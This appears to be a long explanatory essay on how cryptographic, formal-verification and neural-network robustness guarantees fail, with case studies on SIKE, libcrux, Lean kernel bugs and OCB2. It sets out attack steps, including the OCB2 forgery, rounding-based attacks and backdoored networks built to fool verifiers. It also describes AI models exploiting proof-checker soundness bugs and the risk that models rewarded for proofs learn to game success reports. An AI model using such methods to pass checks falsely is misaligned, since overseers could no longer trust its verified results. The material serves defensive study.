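On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, to choose encryption that can resist quantum computers. Later that month, Castryck and Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key. The attack took about 62 minutes on a single processor core, according to a passage that Doge Protocol (2022) quoted on NIST's forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. A later version took about ten minutes.

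Larger keys did little to stop the attack. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that breaking the three larger versions took about 2, 8 and 20 hours. The attack also took under five minutes to solve a smaller challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

SIKE's security proof correctly showed that the scheme was secure if a particular problem was hard, but that problem turned out to be easy. It differed slightly from the general problem of finding an isogeny, because the two parties also told each other where the hidden map sends certain points. The attack needs this extra information, so schemes that do not reveal it survived. Researchers had earlier broken versions of the method with unbalanced parameters, which was a warning.

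An attack like this is easy to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that anyone can run the code of a full attack and see whether it recovers keys. Smaller speed-ups are harder to confirm because nobody can run them to the end. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

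### Hardness assumptions in 2026

Green was writing about attacks found with AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

In November, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of NIST's new standards rely on the difficulty of such problems. The CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains why this doesn't threaten the standards at present. As a quantity n in the problem grows, the attack's running time grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, much more slowly than cryptographers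 had believed possible. But the multiple matters. The standards use n = 256, for which

n^(c · log₂ n) = 2^(64c).

With c = 1, this would be a practical number of steps for a large computing centre, but with c = 20 it would be 2¹²⁸⁰. For the smallest versions of the standards, CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while older attacks need vastly fewer.

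"Hard" can therefore mean two things. Theorists usually mean that the running time grows quickly with the problem's size, while users need the problem to be out of reach at the size they use. If a proof assumes only fast growth, that assumption can turn out to be false without any practical harm. This happened on a larger scale in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorems had assumed this conjecture, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Conversely, a problem whose difficulty grows quickly may still be easy at the size people chose.

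On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the work on lattices. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

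They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so readers can't tell from the announcement which hardness assumptions are false, or whether the affected algorithms had security proofs. The announcement does show that earlier public scrutiny of those algorithms missed something.

Despite this, cryptographers still treat attacks as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not on an absence of attacks. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction is sound, because a scheme nobody has tried to break also has no known attacks.

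Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so it is difficult to judge how much scrutiny a scheme has survived. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. An outsider could then begin to estimate how likely the attacks were to find a flaw if one existed. CIRG already considers Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on less structured lattices meaningful evidence for their security.

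### Checking assumptions during operation

A program can monitor some assumptions while a system is running. It compares measurements with the values the guarantee requires and switches the system to a fallback if they don't match. The fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed.

Ariane 5 had a check of this kind, and it correctly detected that the number was too large. The specification then required the unit to report a failure and shut down, which is sensible if one unit has a random hardware fault and the other can take over. But the standby unit ran the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the engine nozzles swivelled to correct a deviation that did not exist. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that such units always keep sending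 their best estimates. Ignoring the error would have done no harm here, because the number served no purpose after lift-off.

On the 737 MAX, a simple comparison of the two sensors would have revealed the problem, because they disagreed throughout the Lion Air flight. Two sensors are not enough to determine which one is wrong, but MCAS could have stayed off whenever they disagreed. Instead, the crews received several alerts about the consequences of the fault and had to work out the cause themselves. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt noted that the pilots faced multiple alarms at once, which the assumptions used for certification did not include.

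A monitor can also detect a false assumption too late, as when a car first measures the grip of a wet road during an emergency stop. For statistical assumptions, the delay depends partly on how soon the actual outcomes are known. A delivery company knows them within a day, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays a loan.

Reducing false alarms delays detection further. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing had changed. If coverage falls from 90 to 86 percent, such a test has an even chance of detecting the drop after roughly 150 cases. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it takes roughly 800 cases to have the same chance. Until the test detects the drop, people rely on ranges that are too narrow.

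Hardness assumptions are the most difficult to monitor, because someone who secretly solves the problem can decrypt recorded messages without leaving a trace on the sender's or receiver's computer. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It also warned that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later.

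CIRG therefore recommends preparing for an assumption to fail before anyone knows that it has. Developers can encrypt with two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and design systems that let them replace either scheme quickly. A quick replacement protects future messages, but an attacker who has recorded old ones can still read them if they can break the scheme used, or both schemes if two were combined.

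## The code that a proof takes on trust

Some premises of a guarantee concern the trusted computing base. The verification boundary separates the code that proofs cover from the code that people only trust. Several groups have searched for faults on both sides of this boundary.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can continue if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

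The researchers read the code and ran it with a fuzzer that imitated awkward but permitted behaviour of networks and disks, such as delivering a packet twice or stopping halfway through a write. They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code: communication | 5 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Interface code: disk | 3 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
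| Interface code: resource limits | 3 | A server that had fallen far behind could crash the others |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out a repeated request twice without violating the specification |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The interface code connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. It typically had only a few hundred lines, but it contained 11 of the 16 bugs.

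One of these bugs was in Chapar, which is supposed to guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Alice stores "NA" under the name *key* and then replaces it with "Request". Bob reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name *key-effect*. Chapar's servers send each other these updates over UDP, an internet protocol that may lose, reorder or duplicate packets. Carol uses a third server. After it has applied both of Alice's updates, the network delivers the first one again. The server confirms that it has every update this one depends on, then applies it again, overwriting "Request" with "NA". Carol then reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where the request should be.

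The check stops updates from being applied too early, but not from being applied twice. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its implementation used UDP, which is unreliable. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties their model assumes, and suggested fixes such as not using UDP.

The absence of protocol bugs is informative because the same search found 16 bugs elsewhere, so it was evidently able to find bugs. Protocol bugs also occur in unverified systems. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 in a sample of 555 bugs reported over a year in four such systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

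One crash in Verdi is hard to classify as a failure of either the verified code or the code that the proof trusted. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server tried to list the missing entries with a function generated from verified code. The function called itself once per entry until it ran out of stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug because the proof did not cover memory use. But a user would still see verified code crash, even though the crash violated nothing its developers had proved.

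The bug in IronFleet's build tool was worse in one respect, because it could have let any mistake through. The tool read the error count from the verifier's output. If the prover crashed, the output showed a normal-looking count and then a crash message, but the tool stopped reading after the count. IronFleet also came with a prover that could crash on starting, because its developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Together, the two faults made the tool accept every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Testing the tool with such a program exposes the problem at once, and Fonseca and colleagues recommend checks like this whenever developers build the version they will deploy.

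They included checks of this kind in PK, a tool that tests the interface code, the specifications and the verification tools, but not the verified code. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, a test program's assertion that could never fail, and a verifier that reported success after a user interrupted it. Since the researchers designed PK around bugs they already knew about, its success rate on new systems could be lower.

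### Fuzzing a verified compression library

lean-zip had a much shorter but more intensive test. It is a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write in it. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved its main theorem, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

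In April 2026, a researcher removed the theorems and documentation from the code and gave it to another AI agent, so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs outside it.

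The first was in the ZIP unpacker, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the unpacker requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed it.

The second was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each block of data has a 24-byte header. A ZIP file can claim a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1. Then

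24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

but the largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then copies the file's contents into this space and past its end. Attackers can often use such an overflow to take control of a program. If the unpacker had checked the stated size, neither file would have done any harm in lean-zip, but the fault would have remained in the runtime for other programs to trigger.

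The fuzzing tools looked for crashes and misuse of memory, so the result is weaker evidence that files decompress to the right contents. The main theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send anything, so the theorem doesn't explain the clean result. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed much of the result to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in any Lean program.

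### The dispute over libcrux

Users of a verified library need to know which parts of its code are verified and which are not. In 2026, a dispute broke out over whether Cryspen, a company that sells "high assurance" software, had made this clear for its cryptographic library libcrux. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

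One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another resembles the Wi-Fi flaw KRACK. According to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, hpke-rs numbered messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would wrap round to zero and the library would reuse old numbers to encrypt new messages. Test builds would stop with an error at that point, but the builds that users run would carry on.

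A third flaw was in libcrux's verification code for the signature scheme ML-DSA. A verifier has to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. For the smallest version of the scheme, the limit is 131,072 − 78 = 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that libcrux doubled the 131,072, which gave a limit of 262,066. The signature format cannot represent numbers above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The signing code had the right limit, so ordinary tests that sign a message and then verify it would pass. Cryspen merged a fix on 4 March.

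The four flaws in specifications and proofs are of a different kind. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes three of them. One concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, which stores some numbers in compressed form. To decompress a d-bit number x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round down when they divide whole numbers, so the program first adds half the divisor:

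(3,329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and would be correct for compression. For d = 1 and x = 0, it gives 832 instead of 0. The post states that the specification is wrong for every input. This slightly overstates the error, since for d = 11, one of the values in use, it is wrong for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

Another specification left out a step of the encryption. In both cases the specification was wrong but the program that users run was correct. An attempt to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake, because the correct code does not match the wrong specification. The post argues instead that completed proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong specification.

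The third flaw was a lemma stating that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. A working verifier would reject it, but according to the post, nobody had run the verifier on it. By default, the build settings accepted slow proofs without checking them, and nothing in the project's files turned checking on. The project's status page listed this part of the code as fully verified.

In the fourth flaw, a specification defined the product of x and y as x times x. The prover never used the contents of this definition. It relied instead on unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly and therefore contradict the definition. Kobeissi calls the proofs built on these statements unsound, but gives no example of faulty code that passed because of them. The processor itself multiplies correctly.

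### Cryspen's account

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on 12 February 2026. He wrote that its guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the project documents which modules those are, and that users must still trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. Cryspen tests the code against standard examples with known answers, but only on a few common types of processor. One bug escaped these tests because Bhargavan introduced it in code that ran only on processors he hadn't tested. He also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

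When Bhargavan wrote this sentence, it was consistent with what Kobeissi had published, so it is not a denial of the four flaws that Kobeissi later reported in specifications and proofs. The first version of the paper appeared on 5 February, and the flaws in the post from that day were all in unverified code. Kobeissi answered Bhargavan on 12 February with the first three flaws in specifications and proofs, and added the fourth a week later. The paper reached its count of thirteen in a later rewrite and was last revised on 25 June.

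Whether they refute it depends on what "verified code" means. All four are bugs in verified code if the term includes the specifications and proofs, but none is if it means only the program that users run. The status page matters more to a customer than this definition, because someone who read that a module was fully verified would reasonably have assumed that a computer had checked the proof. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen reruns verification automatically and requires all the code to be reverified with every change. Both can be true and a false lemma can still survive if the automatic run uses settings that accept some proofs unchecked.

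Both sides have commercial interests. Cryspen's business depends on its reputation for high assurance. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. Kobeissi complains that Cryspen blocked his account and closed his proposed fixes before adopting them, while Bhargavan asks reviewers to work with the company constructively. Readers don't have to trust either of them on the technical claims, because the files are public and anyone can check that 1,664 is not half of 2^d.

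Bhargavan's experience supports the view that most bugs lie outside the boundary. HACL\*, an older library he helped develop, has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers found mistakes in the specifications twice. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up just over 1 percent of the code.

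### Amazon's list of exceptions

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. He thought the projects differed in how they managed these failures. Amazon documented the gaps systematically, ran its proofs automatically and described their scope clearly.

A 2024 version of the list that AWS (Amazon Web Services) publishes gives the functions and processors that the proofs cover for each algorithm, and it labels and explains every exception. The proof for one encryption method, AES-GCM, covers only messages made of whole 16-byte blocks. The proof for digital signatures assumes that a multiplication used to check them is correct. All the proofs assume that memory management works. Some of these exceptions are large, but a tester can work through the list, starting with the first one.

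In slides from May 2026, AWS (2026) also describes a document about the soundness of its proofs. The document covers whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

Tests with known answers can find some of the faults that such a list does not rule out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. In FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on keys, the agent always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version. Every proof succeeded and the smallest version passed its tests, so only the tests for the larger versions revealed the error.

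### When the logic and the machine disagree

Verification tools often check a translation of a program. Cryspen uses hax, which translates Rust code into F\*, a language for proofs. Nobody has proved that the translation preserves meaning, so hax is part of the trusted computing base. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* uses a series of small programs, written for the purpose, to demonstrate what can go wrong.

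One of them exploits a command for stating assumptions. The Rust compiler ignores the command, but hax turns it into a fact that the prover may use. The program sets a bit that should be zero, then assumes that it is zero. In F\*, the bit is now both one and zero. Every later claim in that function follows from this contradiction, so F\* reports that it has verified everything.

Another program uses ChaCha20, a cipher that repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The proof library specified only that a rotation produces a number, not which one, so F\* would also have accepted rotations by 15, 11, 7 and 6.

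These programs show what the tool would accept, and none of them is a bug in libcrux. The first works only if a developer writes a false assumption, which a reviewer could look for. Kobeissi also acknowledges that hax does verify simple arithmetic and loops with fixed limits, where the prover rejects code that violates its specification.

In September 2026, a similar mismatch in Lean produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Lean normally evaluates an expression by applying logical definitions step by step. A user can speed this up with the command native_decide, which instead compiles the expression, runs it and accepts the result as fact. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base, and that compiler bugs had already led to proofs of false statements.

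The security company Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using an AI model to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces it to a function that returns part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition correctly returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation could then prove that the result was empty, while native_decide could prove that the same result was the text "a truly marvelous proof". Any theorem can be derived in Lean from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

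The part of Lean that checks proofs had worked correctly. It had accepted the compiled result as an axiom, a statement taken without proof, because the user told it to. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and here the list contained the three standard ones and a fourth from native_decide, which showed that the theorem also depended on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days.

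### A wrong proof in an international standard

Cryptographers write most of their security proofs on paper, and only human readers check them. OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and ISO, the international standards body, included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to decrypt messages.

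OCB2 divides a message into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on. For each position i it computes a secret mask Δᵢ from the key and a number that the sender uses for only one message. If E is the underlying cipher and ⊕ is XOR, every block except the last becomes

Cᵢ = Δᵢ ⊕ E(Δᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ).

The last block is XORed with a pad, E(Δᵢ ⊕ len), where len encodes the block's length. This formula uses the mask once, while the first uses it twice. Rogaway's proof relied on a theorem that holds only if the same mask is never used in both ways.

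An honest sender never does so, but an attacker can take an encrypted two-block message and send the receiver a one-block message with the same number. Block 1 is now the last block, so the receiver uses Δ₁ in the second way after the sender has used it in the first.

To exploit this, the attacker gets the sender to encrypt two full blocks, the first of which is equal to len. Then C₁ = Δ₁ ⊕ E(Δ₁ ⊕ len), which is the pad for a one-block message XORed with Δ₁. The attacker sends C₁ ⊕ len as the forged block. The receiver XORs this block with the pad, which gives Δ₁ ⊕ len, and computes the expected tag as

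E(3Δ₁ ⊕ Δ₁ ⊕ len) = E(2Δ₁ ⊕ len) = E(Δ₂ ⊕ len),

because in the arithmetic that OCB2 uses, 3Δ₁ ⊕ Δ₁ = 2Δ₁, and 2Δ₁ is the mask for the second position. But E(Δ₂ ⊕ len) is also the pad that encrypted the sender's second block. The attacker knows that block before and after encryption, so M₂ ⊕ C₂ gives the correct tag, and the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent.

SIKE failed because its proof depended on a false assumption about a mathematical problem. The attack on OCB2 works even if the cipher E is perfect, because the mistake was in the proof. That mistake stood for fourteen years in a published paper. For nine of those years OCB2 was also in an international standard, which ISO later revised to remove it. A proof assistant would have required Rogaway to show that the theorem's condition held before using the theorem, and that step would have failed.

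### Small kernels and second checkers

Proof assistants are large programs with bugs, so many of them leave the final check to a small part called the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that in Lean, other parts of the system search for a proof and write it out in a very simple language, and the kernel then checks it. If those parts produce an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it, so users only need to trust the kernel.

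Kernels can be wrong too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. On 25 July 2026, a project posted online claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, but the proof was wrong. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel did not fully check certain nested definitions, so a malicious program could make it accept any statement.

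nanoda did not have this bug, but an older version had a different one, and the false proof exploited both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the project had passed a week-old copy of nanoda, and that the developers had fixed the second bug a week before anyone reported the first. Ramana Kumar, who found the kernel bug, believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report about nanoda.

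Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that triggers both. The best protection in this case was keeping the second checker up to date.

AI models have made such searches much more productive. Earlier in July, another researcher had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug. However, Lean (2026) explains that exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had easier ways to cheat. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall, 2026).

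In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more ways to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three. The checker nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, though the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

Another of the three came from the counter Lean uses to track how many parts of a program are using each object, so that it can free the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped round after about 4.3 billion uses, and Lean could then free memory that was still in use. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a false statement. Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were unaffected, which is a good reason to write checkers in other languages.

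All three attacks need specially constructed input, so they are a much smaller concern for people checking their own proofs than for people who accept proofs from strangers or from AI systems trained to get proofs accepted.

Checkers can also be tested directly, and the Lean Kernel Arena does this by running independent checkers on a collection of valid and false proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, the page for an experimental checker, reports that the checker rejected all 49 false proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. Rejecting two valid proofs is a failure of completeness, which is inconvenient but safe. The results on the false proofs are evidence of soundness only for the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought to include.

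### Listing axioms and rerunning proofs

Listing the axioms a proof uses exposes a different set of faults. It exposed the false proof of Fermat's theorem, but it would not have exposed the Collatz bug, because Openwall used that bug to prove that 0 = 1 without any extra axioms.

The list should cover everything a proof depends on, including libraries. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined proofs that an AI agent had written about a program for SHA-256, a widely used function for computing digital fingerprints. The agent's files contained no step marked "Admitted", which makes the proof assistant accept a statement without proof. But the proofs used an installed library's lemma that ended with "Admitted", and a search of only the agent's files would have missed it.

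Tools can enforce such a list automatically. One from Lean's community, comparator, accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids native_decide. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends checks this strict when developers reward AI models for finding proofs. Before version 4.20.0, one of Lean's proof-search commands could report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem, and a model rewarded for such reports could learn to produce them.

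A proof about one version of the code does not cover the next, so Amazon and Cryspen rerun their proofs automatically to catch faults that appear when the code changes. A rerun is useful only if it checks every step, stops on any error and starts from the original files instead of saved results. The false lemma in libcrux and the build tool in IronFleet are examples of the first two conditions failing. Adding a deliberately false theorem to each run would detect a verifier that accepts everything, but not one that skips only slow proofs. To detect skipped proofs, developers need a count of the steps that the verifier accepted without checking, which should be zero.

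Even a kernel that checks every step of a proof relies on arithmetic code that somebody else wrote. Lean uses the GMP library for exact calculations with very large whole numbers. Since September 2026, building Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Verifiers for neural networks usually calculate with rounded numbers instead, and rounding alone can make them certify something false.

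## Numerical approximation

Proofs about neural networks and private algorithms usually treat every quantity as a real number, with as many digits as it needs. Computers store most of these quantities in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, and round any result that doesn't fit. A guarantee about real numbers therefore has the extra premise that rounding never changes the answer.

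### Sums that depend on precision and order

Single precision, which neural networks often use, keeps 24 significant binary digits, while double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The number 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, this means that

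2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Reordering the sum changes it too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in single precision.

The order of addition makes no difference for real numbers, so software usually adds in whichever order is fastest. The fastest order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network processes at once. Graphics processors split long sums among many units working in parallel, so the order can change from one run to the next.

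Rounding errors are usually tiny, and unlike the overflow on Ariane 5, they don't stop the program. They matter because a robustness certificate depends on whether the correct label's smallest lead is above zero. If a verifier calculates a lead of 0.0000001 and rounding can shift the network's scores by 0.000001, the predicted label may still change.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

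Researchers usually test a network's robustness with both a verifier and an attack program, which searches for an allowed change to an image that flips its label. Suppose that, of 1,000 test images, the verifier certifies 620 with the correct label, and 680 still have the correct label after the attack. If the verifier is sound, the network is robust on at least 620 images and at most 680. The 60 images in between are undecided, because the verifier could not certify them and the attack could not break them. A better verifier might raise the lower bound, and a better attack might reduce the upper one.

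If the attack breaks a certified image, that image's certificate is wrong, but the totals may not reveal it. If five of the 620 certified images were among the 320 that the network got wrong or the attack broke, the totals would still be 620 and 680. Researchers therefore have to compare the results image by image. If they find no conflict using a weak attack, the result is only weak evidence that the certificates are correct.

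The undecided images can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two networks that classify small photographs, when each pixel value can change by up to 2/255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
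|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the wide one could still be the more robust of the two.

### Breaking a complete verifier's claims

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images that were certified as robust but that the network still misclassified after a small change. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. It turns the search for the correct class's smallest lead over the other classes into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

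The researchers first darkened a certified image until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the correct label's lead in score over the other labels closest to zero. Next, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of the resulting image and kept those that reduced the lead. They repeated this until the network gave the wrong label or they ran out of attempts.

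They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, using five ways of computing the network's convolutions, the layers that apply the same small filter all over an image. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable method and accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the last step was unnecessary because the network already mislabelled the image the verifier had found.

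This attacker needs to control the starting image as well as the change, since an ordinary photograph is unlikely to be so close to the limit of what the verifier can certify. A cruder verifier can also be harder to fool. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN only with a network they had built for the purpose.

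Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered images and ordinary networks. They targeted certificates that give a radius within which the label cannot change. For a linear classifier, which labels x by the sign of w·x + b, the exact radius is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 3, the radius is two thirds, but a program that rounds to three decimal places reports 0.667. An input 0.6668 away may have a different label even though the certificate covers it. Real programs keep far more digits, so Jin and colleagues moved each image as far as the reported radius allowed towards the nearest point where the label changes, and tried many slightly different roundings of the result.

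They succeeded on more than half of the images for random linear classifiers, up to 23 percent for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15 percent for a neural network. In these tests they measured the size of each change with ordinary floating-point software, which can round the size down. When they required the true size to be within the radius, they still succeeded sometimes, but less often.

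Many of these violations make little practical difference. Someone who relies on a radius of 0.667 is hardly worse off if the true radius is 0.66667. But the errors can be much larger for some data and models, and Jin and colleagues showed that even reducing the reported radius by 0.1 does not always prevent the attack.

### Networks built to deceive verifiers

An attacker who supplies the network can do more damage. If a company accepts a stranger's network only when a verifier certifies it as robust, the stranger has a reason to design one that the verifier wrongly certifies.

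In 2021, Zombori and colleagues did this by exploiting rounding errors in the solver inside a verifier. They built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that can completely change the network's behaviour, and the solver failed to detect it. Szász and colleagues later ran this attack against several verifiers. It worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use an optimisation solver in some form, but not against β-CROWN in double precision, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly or DeepZ.

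More careful arithmetic in the verifier would stop that attack, but not another that Szász and colleagues describe. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the real-number network, and practically sound if they are correct for whatever the deployed network computes. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 in single precision. This needs no rounding, so the verifier gets the correct real-number answer, 1. If the deployed network evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ instead, rounding makes the result 0, which the verifier has ruled out. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because its answer was already exact.

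Szász and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that some orders or precisions of arithmetic activate. The networks recognised handwritten digits with 98.11 percent accuracy when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11 percent when it was active. The researchers ran three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. They then tested the seven verifiers named above and RefineZono, with three versions of β-CROWN, making ten configurations in all.

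| Network | Environments that activated the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to precision | Single or double precision, depending on the version | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Sensitive to order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, the first order-sensitive network worked normally when it processed ten images at a time but failed when it processed them one by one. A company that tested it only in batches would have missed the failure.

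The last row is weaker evidence of danger because none of the eight environments added the numbers in an order that activated the backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect the backdoor anyway, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use. All four rows concern networks that someone designed to deceive. They show that a certificate cannot protect a buyer from a malicious supplier, but not how often rounding invalidates certificates for honestly trained networks.

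### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

It is hard to test whether a verifier is sound when nobody knows the right answers. In the 2023 competition for neural-network verifiers, the tool Marabou reported verifying every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool could refute any of these results, but they later turned out to be unsound.

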